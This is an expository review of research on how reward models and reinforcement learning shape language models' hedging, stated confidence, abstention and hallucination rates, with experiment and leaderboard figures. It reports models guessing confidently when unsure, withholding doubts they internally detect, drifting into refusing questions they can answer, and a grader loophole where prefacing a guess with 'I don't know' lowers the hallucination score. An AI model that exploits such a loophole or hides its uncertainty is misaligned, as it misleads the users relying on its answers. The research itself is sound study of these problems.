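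These reward models also reward correct answers. The four newer ones picked the correct solution to a mathematics problem over a wrong one 75 to 85% of the time, so *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) goes too far in arguing that truth has no influence on training with human feedback. But a model can drop a hedge on any question, while it can give someone's correct birthday only if it has learned the date. Training could therefore change the wording of every answer while making only some of them more accurate, even if the reward for being right is larger than the reward for dropping a hedge.

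Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activity over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference as a "hedging" direction. For each new answer, they then deleted the part of the model's activity that lay along this direction. The penalty fell to less than 4 points in all five models, and their average score on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

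After the correction, Skywork Llama 8B scored the plain version of a correct MMLU answer higher 65.4% of the time when it had ranked that answer first, and 33.7% of the time when it hadn't. Its scores therefore contained some information about which answers were doubtful, which the penalty had hidden. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected scores, so we don't know whether such a model would keep its hedges.

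### Rewarding a high number

Models can also state their confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same reply, one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models usually favoured the copy with the higher score, even for replies that had lost the original comparison.

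Language models showed a matching change. Leng and colleagues asked versions of Llama 3 8B and Tülu 2 7B to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on multiple-choice questions. The ratings were spread out before preference training and mostly near the top afterwards.

The reward model's bias toward high confidence scores can't be the whole cause, though. In the researchers' baseline runs, the training prompts included no request for confidence scores, so the reward model had few if any to reward. The trained models were still worse calibrated than the ones they started from. Perhaps the reward model gave higher rewards to firm replies in general, and the trained models' firmness carried over when someone later asked for a number.

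Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. The first retrains the reward model on four copies of each comparison, so that a preferred reply scores higher with a high number and a rejected reply scores higher with a low one. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the reply without its confidence statement, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a reply scores 1 point above average, stating 0.9 adds 0.8 points and stating 0.1 subtracts 0.8. If it scores 1 point below average, the signs reverse.

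Both methods gave lower calibration error than ordinary training across six datasets, with similar or better accuracy. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, the first method cut calibration error by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73. Asking the model for its confidence during training while keeping the original reward model worked less well than either correction, so the gains didn't come just from practice at stating confidence.

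The second formula is not a proper scoring rule. The adjustment is linear in s, so a model does best by stating 1 if it expects an above-average score and 0 if it expects a below-average one. This can teach a model to separate its better answers from its worse ones, but it gives the model no reason to state an intermediate confidence such as 70%. Both methods also use preferences or reward scores in place of correctness, so they inherit any errors in those.

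### A length penalty with side effects

Developers often correct one bias in a reward model at a time. Lamparth and colleagues show how this can make a different bias worse. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with Skywork Llama 8B as the reward model, and subtracted points for long replies. The heaviest penalty was 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times, with these average results:

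| | No length penalty | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reply length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Right answer has higher confidence than wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The last row gives AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (50% is no better than guessing). This measure of failure prediction fell along with accuracy. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the damage.

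Lamparth and colleagues connect the rise in confidence to hedging, because hedges add tokens. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens, so the heaviest penalty deducts about 0.7 points for it, on top of whatever the reward model deducts. This explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the drop in accuracy, which may have happened because the model reasoned less before answering.

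In the runs without a length penalty, the model's stated confidence didn't change, even though the reward model strongly penalized hedges. A reward model biased against hedges therefore doesn't always make the model it trains more confident. The model in these runs had already been through post-training and stated 80% confidence on average, so it may have had few hedges left to remove.

A test of the reward model alone can't show whether training will teach a model to drop its hedges, partly because exp(r/β) multiplies the reference model's probabilities. The same reward scores can therefore produce different habits in different models. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of replies can distinguish a successful correction of a reward model's bias from one that has shifted the problem elsewhere. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and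 found that none reported enough to rule out a shift. Fein and colleagues tested their hedging fix only on existing replies, so the same caution applies to it.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The evidence so far has been about words and stated numbers, but post-training also seems to disturb the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but much less so after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report on the model as evidence that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. Moon also found more overconfidence in small open models after preference training.

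Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed one model, Tülu 3 8B, through each stage. They asked 22,267 factual questions and called an answer confident if the model gave its words an average probability of at least 95%. The percentages in the second and third columns are shares of all questions:

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Number of confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
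|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5% | 0.3% | 63 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 258 | 8% |
| Preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 621 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 852 | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that confident errors rose almost fourteenfold. But the model also gave confident answers about four times as often, and most of them were right. The share of confident answers that were wrong slightly more than tripled, from 4% to 13%. That is still too high, because no more than 5% of answers given at 95% confidence or above should be wrong. This overconfidence also started before preference training, so biased reward scores can't be the only cause.

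The exact sizes of these changes are doubtful because the paper's tables disagree. One table gives 38 confident errors for the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, and another gives 63. Accuracy falls after post-training in one table but rises in another on the same two sets of questions. Confident errors increase in all of these comparisons, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

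When Huang and colleagues removed the chat formatting from the prompt, about half of the additional confident errors disappeared in Mistral 7B, two-thirds in Qwen 3 8B and 85% in Llama 3 8B. These figures don't fully support their conclusion that most of the increase comes from changes in the models themselves and not from the chat format. The result is of little help to users, who normally use these models in a chat, but it suggests that much of the confidence comes from a way of replying that the prompt can switch on or off.

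One possible cause is the training score used in direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. The score keeps improving as the gap between the preferred and rejected replies widens, however wide it already is. Huang and colleagues capped this gap. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral 7B made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it. After one pass, it made 1,591 with the cap and 1,630 without it, so the cap mainly helps when training is long.

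### Is the knowledge lost or only unreported?

A model that is poorly calibrated after training may no longer be able to tell its good answers from its bad ones, or it may still tell them apart but give them confidence scores that are too high. The second problem is much easier to fix. Moon reports that Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted a single number, the temperature.

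Raising the temperature makes a model's probabilities more even without changing their order. Suppose a model gives two possible answers 70% and 30%. If training squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, the first answer rises to 84%. A temperature of 2 takes the square roots and rescales again, which returns the first answer to 70%, so training has exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying information. But if training pushes a 70% answer to one question and a 95% answer to another both to 99%, no temperature can make them differ again.

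The main question is therefore whether right answers still tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. In the length-penalty experiment they did, though less reliably than before. Leng and colleagues also found that ordinary preference training weakened this tendency in the confidence models state. Both results suggest that models lose some ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, at least in the confidence they report.

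Other results depend on the training method. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* found that after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model's confidence predicted correctness poorly before it began reasoning but well once it had finished. After another method, on-policy distillation, wrong chains of reasoning could have higher confidence than right ones. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it keeps the chains in the same order of confidence.

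*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration in Qwen3 4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Average calibration error fell to 0.034, and AUROC was 0.879, compared with 0.809 for a version given more reinforcement learning instead. But the fine-tuning examples came from the same seven tasks as the test, so the fine-tuning may have given the model new information about when it is right, as well as recovering information it already had.

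On balance, much of the information seems to survive ordinary preference training, as it did in the reward model that Fein and colleagues corrected. It is less clear that users see it. Adjusting the temperature after training can correct a probability, but it does not add "I think" to a sentence. DeVilling gives the example of a model that answers 35 of 50 questions correctly and is 70% confident in each answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if every reply reads "The answer is X", a person who trusts them all will be wrong 30% of the time.

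A penalty on hedges could also mislead developers. In the example with β at 0.5, hedges became much rarer although the model was unsure just as often. A developer who counted only hedges would think the model had become more confident. To detect the remaining doubt, the developer has to look at the model's probabilities or ask the same question many times and see whether the answer changes.

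## Does training on right-or-wrong rewards make models answer when they should not?

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for everything else. Hedging doesn't lower the score as long as the grading program can find the final answer. But a model that declines to answer always gets 0, even though a guess would sometimes earn the point.

### How a lucky guess crowds out "I don't know"

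Suppose a model writes eight replies to one mathematics problem. Three are "I don't know", four are wrong answers, and one is right by luck. The average reward is 1/8, or 0.125. The training algorithm compares each reply with that average, then makes better replies more probable and worse ones less so, in proportion to the gap:

| Reply | Number | Reward minus average | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
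| Right answer | 1 | +0.875 | +0.875 |
| Wrong answer | 4 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | −0.125 | −0.375 |

Each abstention loses as much as each wrong answer. But answering gains 0.375 overall, because the one right answer gains more than the four wrong ones lose, while abstaining loses 0.375. Over many rounds, the model abstains less and less.

More generally, if the model abstains in a share x of its replies and its answers are right with probability p, the average push towards answering is

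x × (1 − x) × p

per reply. With x = 3/8 and p = 1/5 this comes to about 0.047, or 0.375 for eight replies, as in the table.

### When the push disappears

The formula gives zero when x is zero. If the model never produces "I don't know" during training, the algorithm has no abstentions to discourage.

Training also changes the model very little when p, the chance of a right answer, is tiny. A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so nearly every batch of eight replies would contain no right answer. All eight would score 0, none would beat the average, and the model would not change. The same would happen with every batch for a problem that has no answer, because p is then exactly zero.

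A penalty for moving away from the starting model can also preserve abstentions. With such a penalty, ideal training divides the odds of abstaining by 1 − p + p × e^(1/β), where p is the share of the starting model's answers that are right and β is the size of the penalty. If a model starts out abstaining half the time and a fifth of its answers are right, its abstention rate falls to 47% when β is 2, 31% when β is 0.5, and 0.02% when β is 0.1.

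This reasoning treats each question separately, but a model uses the same parameters for every question. Training on problems it sometimes gets right can therefore make it more likely to give answers to problems nobody could solve.

### Refusals before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) looked for this kind of spillover in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems that all had answers. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

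They then gave the models questions without answers. Some were word problems and some were factual, such as "where are all aliens located?" Others were competition problems that a model had altered, for example by deleting a condition. In one, the task is to find the number erased from a list of consecutive integers starting at 1, given the average of the rest. The altered version omits the condition that the list starts at 1, so there is no single solution. A model trained in the usual way assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

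Refusals fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards, and the other three ended at 1% or less. But the models were already answering most of these questions before training, when their average refusal rates were between 0 and about 20%.

The scoring counted a model as declining to answer only if it wrote the exact words "I don't know" in the space for the answer. A model that wrote "no unique solution" there would have counted as answering, so some of the fall could come from a change in phrasing.

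Shi and colleagues also repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. These are the refusal rates after each kind of training:

| Model | Word problems: usual training | Word problems: 10% unanswerable | Factual questions: usual training | Factual questions: 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
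| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't by itself stop models from abstaining. The smallest model barely changed on mathematics, but this may be because it produced "I don't know" too rarely for the algorithm to reward, which is the reverse of the x = 0 case. Its average refusal rate reached about 90% when 30% of the problems were unanswerable.

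The added caution lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 90 to 85% on school mathematics and from 57 to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems. The effect on answerable factual questions is unknown, because all five tests with answerable questions were mathematical. A model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions might be refusing many answerable ones too.

The original fall in refusals could have come from the reward, which gave no credit for "I don't know", or from the data, since a model that sees 40,000 solvable problems in a row could learn that problems have solutions. Adding unanswerable problems changed both the reward and the data. To separate their effects, researchers would have to keep the solvable problems and give partial credit for abstaining.

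### Reasoning models and missing information

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on a much wider range of questions. Their 20 datasets include more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, because nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, or a detail is missing. For example, an owner asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. Asking for the weight counts as abstaining, as does adding a caveat or giving a partial answer.

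The most direct evidence on right-or-wrong rewards comes from Tülu 3, because its developers released a version from each stage of training. On most kinds of question, recall rose during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then fell after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. But on questions with missing context, recall had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the fine-tuning examples included few such questions.

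The paper's best-known figure, an average drop of 24% in abstention, is less direct evidence. It compares two reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before answering, with the ordinary models they came from. These two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, learned to reason through fine-tuning on examples, not through a right-or-wrong reward of their own. They may have learned from those examples to always reach an answer. Abstention also dropped on mathematics and science questions with the necessary facts removed, even though reasoning models should be strongest in those subjects.

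Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of math problems and got worse on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on them. If so, at least part of the failure is that models don't report what they can detect. A system prompt describing when not to answer raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models.

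The grader was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose grades matched human labels 88% of the time. The tested models are also old, so the ranking is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

Neither study measured stated confidence, although Shi and colleagues call the new answers confident. In Huang and colleagues' figures for Tülu 3 8B, reinforcement learning on checkable answers mostly increased the number of confident answers, and about the same proportion of them were wrong as before.

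### How AA-Omniscience counts a hallucination

Experiments on small models don't show how often the leading ones guess. The fullest public record of that comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models can't search the web. They are told to give just the answer, but also that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong.

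A grader marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate's denominator excludes questions the model got right, so the rate measures how often a model that fails to produce the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. A model can therefore answer more questions correctly than its rivals and still have a high rate. In November 2025, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5 got about 49 wrong and Grok 4 about 39.

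A low rate does not mean that a given answer is likely to be right. Claude 4.5 Haiku was better at declining to answer, with a rate of only 26%, but its accuracy was much lower, at 16%. By a rough calculation that ignores partly correct replies, 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 56% for GPT-5, so its answers were no more trustworthy.

A model can get a low rate just by declining to answer. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 1%.

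The test also reports a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Each error loses 1 point, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%, though this isn't in the prompt. Jackson and colleagues note that a model declining every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36 models.

The grader's instructions include an example in which a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, then offers two possible names, one of them right. The grader counts this as not attempted, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by putting "I don't know, but it could be" in front of its guesses.

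### The record in 2026

At the start of the year, Google's models were among the most likely to guess. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for that model, and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, which was also the most accurate model at the time. By April, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20.

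At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 15% for Google's new model, compared with 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy and the hallucination rate together determine how many questions each model got wrong:

| Model, original questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% |
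| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 40% | 6% | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 8% | 42% | 15% |

Both companies cut their models' errors by 30 points or more, but in different ways. OpenAI's reduction came mostly from more correct answers, and its newer model's share of abstentions and partly right replies rose by only 6 points. Google's newer model got slightly fewer questions right and declined to answer far more often. The two newer models had almost the same net score, 43 for GPT-6 Astra and 42 for Argon.

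In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its question set by removing questions that had become too easy or were public, adding new ones, and revising some that were ambiguous or wrong. Argon's rate was 15% on the old set and 4% on the new one. Because the model was the same, figures from before and after the change shouldn't be combined into one trend.

On the new questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Google's next model, Carbon, a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had 50%. The most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page was Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% right and a net score of 46. That implies about 22% wrong, which is roughly 69% of the questions it didn't get right:

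| Model, new questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 18% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |

Although Carbon's rate is nearly three times Argon's, most users would probably prefer Carbon because it got 10 more questions right per hundred and only two or three more wrong. Argon would score higher only if the penalty for an error were about 4 points or more.

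The newest American models still compete on accuracy. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on this measure, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

### Did the leaderboards cause it?

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because the main benchmarks reward only accuracy. Some of the evidence here fits this explanation. The models answered difficult questions wrongly even though the prompt invited them to decline, so the prompt did not force them to answer. The most accurate model in the last table is also the most likely to guess when it lacks the answer.

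But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all face the same public benchmarks, and their models' rates on the new questions ranged from 4% to about 69%, so pressure from those benchmarks can't be enough on its own to make a model guess. Anthropic's results don't fit any simple explanation. When the test began, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the company's lead to its low hallucination rate. A year later, its best models led on accuracy and guessed far more than Google's.

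Google's reversal could even support the argument, because by then a prominent leaderboard penalized guessing. Artificial Analysis attributed part of Argon's rise in its overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, to fewer hallucinations. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the current index and avoiding hallucinations 5%.

These weights imply a confidence threshold that the index doesn't state. If c is a model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate, turning an abstention into an answer raises the combined score when the answer's chance of being right is above

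1 / (2(1 − c) + 1 − h)

For Carbon this is about 58%, and for Claude Opus 5.5 about 84%. For Fable 5.1 it is roughly 100%, so even a certain answer would hardly help. Each right answer shrinks the denominator of the hallucination rate, so the errors already made count for more. A developer who tuned a model to this score would have a reason to make it decline to answer more often. However, nearly all the rest of the index rewards success at a task and gives nothing for admitting failure.

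None of this identifies a cause. Argon differs from Gemini 3 Pro in many ways besides how readily it declines to answer, and Google could have changed the reward, the training data or the instructions given to the model. It could also have been responding to customers who complained about invented facts. Comparing models from different companies has the same problem, because each company makes hundreds of choices and we see only the finished models. To test the effect of the reward, researchers need to train two copies of the same model with different rewards, as in the small experiments by Shi and colleagues.

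The record also doesn't show how confident the model was. Models are prompted to give only an answer, so one that is 55% sure and one that is 99% sure can reply with the same name.

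## What happens when training pays for "I don't know" or for accurate confidence?

If right-or-wrong rewards teach models to guess, a different reward should teach them to guess less. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model that differ only in the reward. They have mainly tried two kinds of reward. One gives "I don't know" a higher score than a wrong answer. Under the other, the model must answer every question and is rewarded for stating an accurate probability that its answer is correct.

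### Right, wrong and "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with another model grading the answers. In one version, a right answer earned 1 point and everything else lost 1. In the other, "I don't know" scored 0 instead. This three-way reward uses the familiar penalty of 1 point per error, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when the chance of being right is above 50%.

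Under the three-way reward, the earlier batch of eight replies, with one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, averages −0.375. Each abstention scores 0, so the three together are 1.125 above average and the five answers together are 1.125 below it. If four of the five answers had been right, the average would have been +0.375, putting the abstentions below average and the answers together above it. Training therefore encourages abstention on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourages it on those it usually gets right.

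These are the results on CRAG for Llama 3.1 8B, which also received retrieved documents with each question:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-way reward led to 3.7 fewer right answers and 20.1 fewer errors per hundred questions, or more than five errors avoided for each right answer lost. On three question sets not used in training, it led to 9.2 fewer right answers and 31.8 fewer errors per hundred, or about 3.5 errors avoided for each right answer lost. That trade-off is worse, but most users would still accept it.

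Larger models also made fewer errors after this training. Averaged over the four question sets, Llama 3.3 70B's errors fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, and its right answers stayed at about 51%. The improvement was smaller than the 8B model's, which had more errors to remove. Wei and colleagues don't report a 70B model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the third outcome.

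Developers still have to decide how much an abstention should earn. If it earns a points, answering pays when the chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. Three versions of the 8B model show the effect:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

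Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 prevented about seven errors for each right answer lost. Raising it again to 0.5 prevented 3.6 errors but lost 6.1 right answers. Wei and colleagues recommend 0, but their main measure is the share right minus the share wrong, which is the score that training with a reward of 0 aims to maximize. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 does better, with 51.6 points per hundred questions compared with 49.2.

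A smaller experiment had less encouraging results. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. Right answers earned 1 point and wrong ones lost 1:

| Reward for abstaining | Granite 2B: right | Granite 2B: wrong | Granite 2B: abstained | Qwen 4B: right | Qwen 4B: wrong | Qwen 4B: abstained |
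|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 46% | 46% | 7% | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| 0 | 15% | 6% | 78% | 56% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48% | 10% | 41% |

The same reward of 0.3 made one model abstain on every question and the other on 41% of them. Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. But before any training, Qwen got 65% right and 27% wrong when it had the "I don't know" option. Training with the reward of 0.3 reduced both its errors and its right answers by 17 per hundred questions, while the reward of 0 reduced right answers by about ten per hundred and errors by almost none. The test had only about 100 questions, so some of these differences could be chance.

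On open-ended mathematics, Granite said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its replies before training, so the reward for abstaining had almost nothing to reinforce. After training it never abstained, though its errors fell from 54% to 34% because it got better at mathematics. In another run, the researchers tried to make it abstain by first fine-tuning it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". This run ended with fewer errors (26% rather than 34%) but also far fewer right answers (35% rather than 66%). The two runs also used slightly different rewards for abstaining, so the fine-tuning may not account for the whole difference.

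### Drifting into silence

A model trained with a penalty for errors can stop answering questions it knows the answers to, even as its average reward rises. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove this and explain why it happens in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*.

Suppose an error costs 4.5 points, so that answering pays only above 82%. The model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. These are the average scores for three policies:

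| Policy | Average score per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −1.475 |
| Answer nothing | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.225 |

The third policy is best, but training may not reach it. The model starts by answering nearly everything, and its heavy losses on hard questions push it towards declining. Because it uses the same parameters for every question, it also becomes less likely to answer the easy ones. If it had separate parameters for each question, it would learn to decline the hard ones and keep answering the easy ones.

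The easy questions should then pull the model back, since answering them still pays. But if the model answers with probability s, the average push towards answering is

s × (1 − s) × (average score for answering)

This is the earlier formula for right-or-wrong training, with the average score in place of p. The first two factors multiply to 0.25 at s = 0.5, but only to about 0.001 at s = 0.001. At that point the model rarely tries an answer, so it rarely receives the higher reward that would reinforce answering.

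The penalty for moving away from the starting model does little to prevent this, because its pull contains the same factor, s × (1 − s), and fades along with the reward's pull. The penalty is also small. If the starting model answers each question 88% of the time, the penalty for declining everything is β × ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1β. With β at 0.01, that is 0.02 points per question, while declining everything raises this model's reward by about 1.3 points.

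The average reward rises from about −1.3 towards 0 throughout, so a developer who watches only that number will think the training is working.

GRPO, a common training method, can also cancel out the size of the penalty for wrong answers, because it divides each reward's gap from the batch average by the batch's standard deviation. In a batch of seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer scores −2.65 whether the penalty was 4.5 points or 1. One right answer among seven abstentions scores +2.65. Once answers are this rare, the model learns to answer when it is at least 50% confident, instead of the intended 82%.

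Che and colleagues reproduced the drift in Qwen2.5 1.5B, using short factual questions. The model had to start with one of two words, which committed it to answering or refusing. On 500 questions that it usually got right, its median probability of answering fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, in all three runs. When the researchers made it answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. In a control, they changed only one thing, removing the reward signal from the hard questions. The median then stayed at almost 100%, which is strong evidence that losses on the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones.

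A 7B model started out less likely to answer. When allowed to abstain, it answered only about half of the questions it could get right. During training, it stopped answering just as fast, kept abstaining for about 6,000 steps, and then began answering again. Its median probability of answering the easy questions rose to almost 100%, but the mean reached only 65%, so it still usually abstained on some of them. This result comes from a single run.

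The drift can occur only if answering every question in a set scores worse than declining them all. The medical exam results fit this condition. With abstentions worth 0.3, Qwen 4B would have earned about 0.35 per question by answering everything, more than it would have earned by always abstaining. Granite would have earned −0.06 by answering everything. But Granite's silence may have been a sensible response to the reward rather than a training failure, because its more selective version, trained with abstentions worth 0, would have earned 0.32 per question under the 0.3 reward, hardly more than the 0.30 for always abstaining.

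The condition may also explain why the models in *TruthRL* kept answering. With retrieved documents, Llama 3.1 8B gave more right answers than wrong ones even before training. The explanation fits Qwen2.5 7B without documents less well. That model started with 31% right and 48% wrong, and it still answered about a third of the questions after training. The models in *TruthRL* could word their refusals freely, which Che and colleagues did not test.

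A poor grader can also make a model abstain too often. When Wei and colleagues replaced the model that graded answers with a simple rule, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got the rest wrong. A rule that looks for particular wording can mark correct answers wrong, so training rewards answering less than it should.

### Paying for an accurate probability

The second kind of reward, which doesn't involve abstention, gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a model with probability p of being right does best by reporting p, and its average reward is then p².

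Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call training with this reward RLCR. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but a third of the questions lacked one of the two that mattered and another third lacked both. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a probability. A second copy learned from right-or-wrong rewards alone, and the researchers asked it for a probability only during testing:

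| | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other test sets: accuracy | Six other test sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by about 1 point and made calibration nearly perfect. On unfamiliar questions, its calibration error was less than half that of right-or-wrong training, but the model's stated confidence was still off by about 21 points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

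The stated probabilities also became more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On the six other test sets, the RLCR model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 68% of the time. For the copy trained on right-or-wrong rewards, the figure was 50%, no better than chance, because that model reported nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer.

Right-or-wrong training only partly explains this, because in these experiments it mostly left existing overconfidence in place. The model was badly overconfident before training, and its calibration error on unfamiliar questions rose only from 0.40 to 0.46. The error changed even less in two other models, staying at 0.48 in OLMo 2 7B and rising from 0.28 to 0.29 in Qwen3 8B. RLCR lowered it to 0.20 and 0.17 in those two models, respectively.

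RLCR also asks the model to analyse its doubts, and that alone could have explained the improvement. Damani and colleagues tested the effects of the analysis and the reward separately. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward for the same analysis reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Omitting the analysis from the RLCR model raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

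A developer who has already trained a model on right-or-wrong rewards can also train a separate model to predict whether the first model's answers are right. The researchers did this with a 7B model, and its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other sets. Those errors are close to RLCR's, but this method requires running two models.

Rewarding abstention did much less for calibration. Damani and colleagues trained another copy with half a point for "I don't know", then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31. An abstention reward only teaches a model whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. The researchers add that a model rewarded for abstaining may stop attempting hard questions and learning from them. This risk resembles survey researchers' concern about satisficing.

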